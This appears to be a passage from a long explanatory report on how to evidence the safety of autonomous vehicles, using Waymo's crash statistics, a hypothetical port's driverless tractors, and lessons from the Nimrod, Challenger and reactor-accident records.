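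Waymo's count excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was parked in a proper space, because the human data exclude them too. Waymo takes the severity of each crash from police reports and marks it as unknown if it cannot get a report before publication. Apart from any fatal crashes that were excluded or marked as unknown, the number to June 2026 must lie between zero and three.

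Each death raises the mileage needed to match a rate of 1.09 per 100 million:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed at 95% confidence | Highest rate consistent with 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 per 100 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 per 100 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.86 per 100 million |

By June, Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles. Even if none of their crashes had been fatal, that would barely have been enough to support the claim that they are no worse than the average American driver. With a single fatal crash, it would have been too little to rule out a fatal-crash rate 60% above the average.

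The 275 million figure is also only a rough guide for city taxis. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but involves two cars, so an ordinary car is involved in fatal crashes more often than the death rate suggests. Slower city traffic may make fatal crashes rarer, which would lower the benchmark rate. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it has driven far enough.

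### New software, new places and shared faults

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools them because splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and researchers have done the same with earlier technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling measures the average effect of the fleet so far, but a newly released version may be better or worse than that average.

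The two latest releases allow a rough check of whether Waymo's cars have recently become less safe. Between March and June, the cars drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27 more injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 earlier. The difference could be due to chance or a change in where the cars drove, but there is no sign that they were getting worse. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that driverless cars' accident rates looked constant over time, but warn that this is not enough to assume that they are.

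The record may be better evidence for Waymo's process for approving software than for any one version. But each release then counts as only one trial, however many miles it drives, so the evidence is weaker than the total mileage makes it seem. If Waymo had made 30 major releases, all safe, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that fewer than 1 release in 10 is dangerous.

Mileage in some places is also limited evidence about safety in others. Waymo's published comparison covers five areas, none with much snow, and leaves out motorways because the cars have driven few miles on them. A mistake at motorway speed is more likely to kill, so the city results are weak evidence about motorway deaths. There may be little evidence even for a city already in the data. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over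 the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Similar results in different cities are some reason to expect good results in the next one, but the company still has to check its results there.

A fault shared by the whole fleet is the hardest problem for the statistics. One person's bad driving leaves millions of other drivers unaffected, but a bad software update can change every taxi on the same night. The confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, and crashes caused by the same update are not. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If an update made its cars ten times as likely as human drivers to have a serious crash, they would have about eight serious crashes in the first week, compared with three in the whole record.

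The company can also stop the entire fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. If it sends each update to a few cars first, it may find a frequent fault before most passengers are exposed. Testing updates this way would not help with a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a citywide power cut. Faults shared across a fleet are a real risk. CBT News reports a string of recent recalls at Waymo, and a recall normally concerns a defect that many cars share.

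### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most operators publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate. Jang avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Jang collected 2,450 incidents that companies had reported to the American road safety regulator, used a language model to classify the written descriptions, and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes.

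Two differences appeared whichever way the crashes were selected. The share of driverless cars' crashes in which one car turned across another's path was between 23% and 46% of the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another car about 12 times for every 100 times another car struck them. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

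These results help investigators see where the cars behave differently, but they cannot show that the cars are safer. A fleet that had every type of crash ten times as often as human drivers would have the same mix of crash types. The rear-end result may also reflect abrupt braking, since a car that brakes abruptly will be hit from behind more often. Jang found no clear sign of abrupt braking in the cars' movements before impact.

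Empty taxis complicate comparisons of crash severity. Among the more serious driverless crashes that Jang examined, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% for human drivers. About half of the driverless cars had no passengers, and among the occupied ones, 44% of crashes caused an injury. Empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain Waymo's whole record, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

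Companies write the crash descriptions, and the wording can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, which used the companies' descriptions, gave the same result in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded point of contact for the rear-end result.

### Testing behaviour before release

Evidence from mileage comes too late to protect the first passengers, so an outside tester could examine the car's behaviour instead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that need no access to the company's software. One resembles a driving test, with set situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The other estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic by importance sampling, which makes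 dangerous moves by other drivers more frequent.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware, a free driving program that researchers use. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations. In about 3,500 simulated laps, it had an estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests could clearly expose a bad driver, and they also revealed a fault in how Autoware handled a roundabout, which the developers then fixed.

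It is less clear that simulations could certify a good driving system. In the main simulation, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the test did not cover its ability to see them. A similar test for the port would cover everything except the pedestrian detector. The simulated human drivers crashed at almost exactly the real rate, partly because the method adjusts their mistakes to match real crash data.

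Liu and colleagues claim 95% confidence for each situation a car passes in their driving test, but this assumes that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones. The roundabout fault gives reason to doubt that assumption, because it appeared only when two cars were in a very particular position. They did not test Waymo's cars, but they also tried a Tesla on a real track, where it passed all ten cases in two situations. Ten successes support little more than a claim that it fails less than about one time in four.

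### From minor crashes to deaths

Shortly after Kalra and Paddock's report appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year, would then be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal.

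This turns an impossible test into an easy one, but it assumes a stable ratio between crashes and deaths:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Waymo's record shows that such a ratio can change. Its benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about 10 serious ones, but there were only 3. The chance of so few would have been below 1% if the ratio had been the same. The difference is probably because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark, and they are often less severe than collisions at junctions.

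Here the change was in Waymo's favour, and there are reasons to expect the same for deaths. Waymo's cars have no drunk drivers and are designed to keep to the speed limit. When Waymo simulated its software in real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a study of human drivers' fatal crashes cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause. In 2023, a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who realised that somebody was under the car would probably have stopped.

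If the share of serious crashes that kill were five times higher for Waymo than for human drivers, the 95% reduction in serious crashes would mean only about a 74% reduction in deaths. Speed data could help test whether that share is higher. Waymo estimates the sudden change in a vehicle's speed in each crash, which is one of the best predictors of injury. It reports that the change was below 1 mph in 41% of collisions, but the few violent impacts matter much more for predicting deaths.

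The port faces the same choice if it counts late detections, in which a tractor detects a person only just in time to stop. Suppose it has 20 a year in 1,000 demands, and testing has shown one miss for every 200 late detections. That implies 0.1 misses a year, or 1 in 10,000 demands. A new version of the software cuts late detections to five a year. If the ratio has not changed, the miss rate has fallen to 1 in 40,000. But if the new version has fixed only the easy cases, and the remaining five involve people crouching or lying down, there might be one miss for every 50 late detections, and the miss rate would still be 1 in 10,000. To find out, the port can stage those situations with dummies and compare the numbers of misses and late detections.

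## Reducing risk when a component cannot be shown reliable enough

The detector's miss rate is only one of the numbers that determine how many people the port's tractors kill:

deaths a year = demands a year × chance that the tractor does not stop × chance that a strike kills

With the figures invented for the port, this is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 0.02. If the port cannot prove the miss rate, it can reduce the risk in other ways. The table lists these in order of preference, starting with those that depend least on the detector.

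| Measure | What it changes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fence off the lanes | Demands fall almost to zero | Inspections, and records of people getting in |
| Move the canteen so that fewer workers cross | Demands a year | A count before and after |
| Lower the tractors' speed | Chance that a strike kills | Injury records for similar vehicles, brake tests |
| Stop work in fog | Chance of not stopping, by removing hard cases | Miss rates by weather, and a dependable way to recognise fog |
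| Add a laser scanner | Chance of not stopping | Tests of the scanner, and evidence that it and the detector rarely fail together |
| Start with two tractors | Demands while evidence is thin | Results from each stage, and a stopping rule |

### Relying less on the detector

A fence protects people even if the detector never works. Moving the canteen is nearly as dependable, and its effect is easy to measure, because a count of 1,000 demands in a year has a chance error of about 3%. But those 1,000 demands give almost no information about a detector miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

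However, reducing demands does not always reduce misses in proportion. In the earlier weather example, the detector misses 1 person in 100,000 in daylight but 1 in 200 in fog. If the new canteen removed 500 daylight demands a year, it would prevent 0.005 misses a year. Stopping work in fog would remove ten demands a year but prevent 0.05 misses, ten times as many. Even if the fog sensor overlooked one in ten of those demands, stopping work for the rest would prevent 0.045 misses a year.

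Lower speed makes a strike less deadly and gives the tractor more time to stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. But slower tractors may need twice as many hours to do the same work, and so would meet twice as many people. If halving the speed cut the chance that a strike kills from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, the port would have 2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 0.01 deaths a year. That is only half as many as at the original speed, although each strike would be a quarter as likely to kill. The port also cannot use severity figures from car crashes, because a heavy tractor can crush somebody at walking pace.

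### Two modest claims instead of one extreme claim

Showing directly that the detector and scanner together miss only 1 person in a million would take 3 million demands without a miss. Showing that the detector misses only 1 in 10,000 and the scanner only 1 in 100, then multiplying the two rates, would take 30,000 and 300 demands, about a hundredth as many. A modest claim is also easier to check, because a scanner that misses 1 demand in 100 will fail about ten times in 1,000 staged tests, and engineers can study those failures.

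The multiplication adds a further claim, which is that the failures are independent. Suppose that 10% of the detector's misses happen in weather that also blinds the scanner:

- both miss in that weather: 1/10,000 × 10% × 1 = 0.00001
- both miss in other weather: 1/10,000 × 90% × 1/100 = 0.0000009
- total: 0.0000109, or about 1.1 in 100,000

This is eleven times as high as 1 in a million. The scanner still prevents 89% of the deaths, so there is still a case for buying it. But a scanner ten times as good would cut the total by only about 7%, because it would fail just as often in the same weather.

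If even 1% of the detector's misses happened in weather that blinds the scanner, the joint figure would double. To show that the share is below 1%, the port would need about 300 detector misses, none of them in such weather. In normal work, it would take 3 million demands to collect that many misses, as many as it would take to test the pair directly. The port can collect misses faster by staging difficult demands, but then it has to know how common each kind of weather is.

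The detector and the scanner also use the same brakes. The port's fault tree allowed the brakes and their control computer 1 failure in 40,000 demands. If they fail that often, the tractor will fail to stop at least that often, however good its sensors are. Shared software can cause similar trouble. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen or delayed image can corrupt the data before a vehicle combines its sensor readings, so the redundancy comes too late to help.

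### Evidence that different versions fail together

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment on separately written programs, using AI to write them. They gave the original specification, for a missile-defence program, to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the acceptance tests and then processed a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

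That comparison understates the problem. About three-quarters of the expected 115 come from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, so its failures were likely to coincide with others by chance. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, fewer than three shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419. In the most common mistake, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

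Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. Part of this gain came from outvoting the one bad program. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each on average, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

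Neural networks that recognise objects share errors too. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran detectors of different designs on images from a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting misses and false alarms, and all five were wrong together on 4.4%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together on only about 1.2%, even if each of the other four had been wrong half the time. Different designs shared fewer errors than similar ones. Two detectors from the same family were both wrong on roughly 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs.

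A comparison between different kinds of sensor is closer to the port's situation. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-based detector with one that uses lidar, the laser ranging that the port's scanner also uses. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 16% of all objects but 28% of those that the camera detector had missed. Both detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, whereas 2.9% would be expected if their misses were independent. For pedestrians at all distances, the shared misses were 37%, compared with an expected 29%.

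These rates are for single moments and include distant and partly hidden objects, so they are much higher than the rate of failed demands would be. The joint rate is only modestly higher than independence would give, but this is not reassuring, because miss rates within 10 metres are so high that even complete overlap would multiply the joint rate only about fivefold, whereas at the port it would multiply it a hundredfold.

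### A safeguard simple enough to be perfect

Both safeguards tend to fail on the same hard demands, so the port cannot simply multiply their miss rates. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) presents a way to multiply two probabilities despite this.

Their system has a complex channel A, which fails on a demand with probability *p*A, and a channel B so simple that it might be perfect. Perfect means that it would never fail, however long it ran. If *p*B is the probability that B is not perfect, the chance that the whole system fails on a demand is at most *p*A × *p*B. The argument runs as follows:

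1. If B is perfect, it always acts, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary between demands. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no clue about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

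The example behind this work is the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and a target of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down.

A mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do, would spoil the multiplication. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for such mistakes and assume that they always cause failure:

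chance of failure = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

They set *C* at 1 in 100,000, the limit that British guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. With *p*A and *p*B both at 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reducing both *p*A and *p*B by a factor of ten would lower the result by only 9%.

*p*B is the hardest number to defend. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as a share of all the programs that comparable developers might have written for the same task, namely those with a fault that could ever cause a failure. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a figure of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparable programs, all known to be perfect. No such collection exists, so an assessor has to rely on judgement.

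They would base that judgement mainly on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They allot a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 to errors in the proof software, and most of the rest to mistakes in the specification and gaps in what the proof covers. They consider this plausible, but also report that when researchers checked a number of existing formal specifications by machine, most had flaws. Machine checking can find such flaws before the system enters service, but it does little to justify a particular number. A single failure in final testing would invalidate the claim of perfection, and the port would need a new channel B.

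The port's scanner cannot be channel B as it stands, because it is known to miss 1 demand in 100 and is therefore imperfect. The port could instead claim only that the scanner's braking program brakes whenever the scanner returns enough points from an object in the path. The common-cause calculation would still have to include the scanner's blindness in bad weather.

### Stopping when the path is not visibly clear

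The port can deal with much of that blindness by letting the tractor move only while the scanner can confirm that the path is clear, instead of stopping it only when the scanner detects an obstacle. In thick fog, the tractor would then stop and be delayed instead of driving on and killing someone.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a vehicle's main software selects lidar readings that together show an unobstructed path and sends them, with its proposed action, to a small checking program. The checker confirms that the readings came from the sensor and are dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. If either check fails, it blocks the action. The main software handles difficult tasks such as ignoring reflections from snowflakes, so the checker can stay simple enough for engineers to verify. The design still depends on the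 sensor and the brakes working.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, can be good enough for cars. They argue that it cannot be simple enough to verify and also sensitive enough to prevent collisions without braking needlessly, because telling snow from a motorcycle takes complex software. The objection is weaker in a yard, where an unnecessary stop usually wastes a little time, whereas emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. The port could therefore accept a simple monitor that stops vehicles too often, but it would have to watch for staff switching the monitor off.

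### Human supervisors

The port could also pay somebody to watch the tractors on screens and stop one if its detector misses a person. This supervisor is another safeguard with a probability of failure, and must notice the danger and react within seconds. If the detector faces 1,000 demands a year and misses 1 in 10,000, the supervisor would need to intervene about once in ten years.

People become worse at noticing events after watching for a long time while nothing happens. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Jackson and colleagues cite it as a problem with handing control to a human driver. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel.

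A better detector can therefore make its supervisor worse. Suppose that a supervisor fails to catch 1 miss in 10 when misses happen once a year, but half of them when they happen once in ten years. These rates are invented:

| Detector's miss rate | Supervisor's failure rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

The detector has become ten times better, but the detector and supervisor together are only twice as good. The supervisor may also be watching pictures from the same camera the detector uses, so fog would affect them both.

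The port can measure the supervisor's failure rate with unannounced tests that switch off the detector and put a dummy in front of a tractor. Weekly tests would also keep the supervisor more alert, so the measured rate would hold only while the tests continued. A trial in which supervisors expect an emergency every hour would greatly underestimate the failure rate in a job with one emergency a decade.

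### Releasing in stages

A staged release doesn't change the detector, but it limits the harm if the detector turns out to be much worse than the port believes. Suppose it misses 1 person in 100. Two tractors working for three months would face 25 demands, with 0.05 expected deaths, while all 20 working for a year would face 1,000 demands, with two expected deaths.

The size of each stage should depend on the evidence so far. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record, the next stage has at least a 90% chance of passing without a miss only if it has no more than a ninth as many demands as the record so far. After 25 clean demands in the yard, the next stage could have only two. A record of 9,000 clean demands on a test track, which would take 90 days at 100 a day, would justify a full year's work, provided that the track resembled the yard. *The Impact of Operational-Data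 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method called confidence bootstrapping, which bases each stage on a cautious estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure.

Evidence from one part of the yard carries over only partly to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 80% confident in a vehicle and 90% confident that it will do no worse in a new area. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the assessor's confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 90%, and more evidence from the old area would hardly help. The new area in that example was easier than the old one, whereas the port would be moving from quiet lanes to busier ones.

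The port should also decide before each stage what would make it stop. Waiting for a miss is dangerous, and in a short stage a bad detector may not produce one. Late detections are more frequent, so the port can count those instead. At 20 per 1,000 demands, it expects 0.5 late detections in a stage of 25 demands. If it stops after three, it will halt about 1% of stages when the detector performs as expected, and about 88% when late detections are ten times as frequent. This rule would not catch a detector that never recognises people lying down, because such a detector would miss them without any late detections beforehand.

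## Testing a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely

Suppose the port fits the laser scanners and claims in its safety case that the detector and scanner together miss only 1 person in a million. A reviewer cannot check this by watching the yard, because at 1,000 demands a year such a system would miss somebody about once in 1,000 years. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions a far smaller figure for some railway applications, 1 in a trillion per hour, which is one failure in about 114 million years. A reviewer cannot test a figure like that directly but can examine the argument for it.

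### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore add the two cases together:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

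The port's figure of 1 in a million holds only if the detector and the scanner fail independently. Suppose the reviewer sees a 5% chance that they do not, and assumes that the scanner would then fail whenever the detector does, which is once in 10,000 demands:

- independent: 95% × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00000095
- not independent: 5% × 1/10,000 = 0.000005
- total: 0.00000595, or about 6 in a million

About five-sixths of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so halving the doubt about independence would reduce the total to about 3.5 in a million. To bring the total below 2 in a million, the port would have to make the reviewer 99% sure that the failures are independent.

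The correction does not always change a decision. At 6 in a million, the port expects 0.0012 deaths a year instead of 0.0002. Fencing off the lanes as well would prevent about 0.012 deaths in ten years, a benefit worth £24,000, at a cost of £5 million. The ratio of cost to benefit falls from 1,250 to about 210, and the port may still refuse the fences.

When the claimed probability is extremely small, the correction for possible error makes up almost all of the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of an error in the physics were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a billion. The total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but 10²² times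 the physicist's figure.

If an argument that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance is flawed, nearly any mistake that matters will have made the risk look too small, because the true probability can be at most one in a billion lower than claimed but could be far higher. A flawed argument for a probability of 30% could just as easily have overstated the risk.

### How often arguments fail

The reviewer needs some basis for the 5%, and Ord and colleagues looked for one in the record of published science. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though they have good reason to be careful. From these figures, Ord and colleagues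 suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. At that rate, a safety case with 100 calculations would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one mistake.

These are rough guides, because many arithmetic errors don't change the conclusion and many bad arguments never lead to a retraction. Safety cases themselves would provide better evidence, but hardly anyone records it. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures even on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

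Ord and colleagues divide doubt about an argument into doubt about its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If the reviewer is 99.9% sure of the port's theory, 95% sure of its model and 99% sure of its arithmetic, the chance that all three are right is 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Most of the doubt is about the model, which contains the assumption of independence, so checking the arithmetic again would reduce the doubt only slightly.

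A second argument can reduce the doubt. Suppose the port also tests the detector and scanner together in staged bad weather, and the reviewer gives the argument based on these tests a 10% chance of being wrong. If the flaws in the two arguments are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5%, and the total falls to about 1.5 in a million. But arguments can share a flaw, just as components can. If the same engineer chose the weather for the tests and wrote the independence argument, both may leave out the same kind of fog.

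### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a hot air pipe in a compartment beside a fuel tank. In the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

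The manufacturer, BAE Systems, began the safety case in 2001. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. The Ministry of Defence's project team then classed that hazard as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In the British military matrix described earlier, moving a catastrophe from "improbable" to "occasional" raises it from class C to class A.

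The British manual on military air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists what was wrong with the evidence:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
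| Insulation covered the pipe | There were gaps, and some parts had no insulation |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the first error. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At one leak per million flying hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year, which would take about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The gap between the estimated and actual leak rates would be smaller if the estimate was for a single coupling, because each aircraft has many, but then somebody applied a figure for one part to the whole aircraft.

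The estimate for leaking couplings was badly wrong, but even a correct leak rate would probably have described the wrong event. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most probably came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, when a valve, working as designed, released it outside the aircraft and it ran back along the fuselage. Crews had seen fuel escape this way before, but the safety case did not mention the danger.

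The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. By the zero-failure rule, 30 years without such a fire support only a claim that the fleet's yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10. The early years were also weak evidence about later ones, because BAE's predecessor did not add permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989 and the aircraft flew more demanding operations from the late 1990s.

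Someone could have found three of the four errors in the table by inspecting an aircraft or talking to its crew, although it is easier to see which hazard mattered after a fire than before one. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

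### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

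The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last could support only a claim that the risk was below 1 in 8, so neither group could have proved its figure from the shuttle's own record. The engineers' figure was closer to experience with other rockets. A NASA safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring this down to about 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

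The accident was strong evidence against the managers' estimate. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of the first loss coming on the 25th flight was about 0.8%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, that probability was 0.001%, almost 800 times lower. Even someone who had put 99% probability on the managers' figure and 1% on the engineers' should have put only about 11% on the managers' figure after the accident. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

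On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight, the gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would have failed, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that nobody understood it well enough to predict how deep it would go next time. Haddon-Cave saw the same habit in the RAF's response to decades of fuel leaks, and called it by the sociologists' term, "normalization of deviance".

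### Counting damaged reactor cores

Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which a predicted frequency of catastrophe can be compared with a long record. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a reactor's core will overheat and melt. The Reactor Safety Study, an American study from 1975, estimated that this would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). By the end of 2024, the world's power reactors had accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one such accident.

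How many there were depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 accidents | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with Chernobyl | 3 accidents | 1 in 6,700 |
| Each badly damaged core in those accidents | 5 cores | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with four smaller fuel melts at early plants | 9 cores | 1 in 2,200 |

Chernobyl can be left out because its reactor was of a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. Fukushima's three damaged cores can be counted as one event because they shared one cause, a tsunami, so counting them separately exaggerates the statistical evidence. They can also be counted as three, because the prediction is per reactor and three melted cores do more harm than one. The smaller melts can be left out because they involved only a little fuel, in reactors of early designs that have since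 closed.

If the expected number of accidents was one, as predicted, there was a 26% chance of two or more and an 8% chance of three or more. The record is worse than predicted however the accidents are counted, but it clearly refutes the 1975 figure only if one treats the three Fukushima cores as independent. The record is much harder to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, the goal that international guidance sets for new plants. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 0.1%.

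Supporters of a new plant can fairly argue that its design is better than those of the 1970s and that operators learned from each accident, but then they can't use the old record to support their estimate either. From Fukushima to the end of 2024, reactors ran for fewer than 6,000 reactor-years, with no core melt. That supports only a claim that the chance of a melt is below about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. Any lower estimate depends on the fault trees, and many of the older ones left out floods and earthquakes.

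### Four checks for a reviewer

The reviewer should list checkable conditions that must hold for the probability to be as low as claimed. The port's claim requires, among other things, that the scanner works in fog and that both sensors are switched on, which the reviewer can check in the yard.

The reviewer can find out which assumption affects the estimate most by making each one worse in turn and recalculating. The port has tested each sensor separately, so those figures are unlikely to be far wrong, but it has little evidence about how often the two fail together.

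| Assumption | Suppose instead | Joint miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses 1 in 10,000 | It misses 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The scanner misses 1 in 100 | It misses 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Their failures are independent | The scanner fails whenever the detector does | 1 in 10,000 |

The assumption of independence accounts for a factor of 100 in the estimate, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on it. An accident's entry in a risk matrix would not show this because it contains only the final estimate.

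**Who tried to refute it?** A signature is weak evidence of scrutiny. The Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists dialectical examination, in which people argue against the case, as one of four ways to assess confidence in it. The reviewer should ask for a list of objections and what the port changed in response. If the port changed nothing, either the argument was excellent or nobody tried hard to refute it.

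The port can measure how good its critics are by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the critics find 8 of 10 planted errors, so they miss 20%. If they find no real flaw, the chance that one remains is (20% × 20%) ÷ (20% × 20% + 80%), or about 5%. This would justify the figure used earlier, but only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted errors. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because they can include mistakes that the person planting errors didn't think of.

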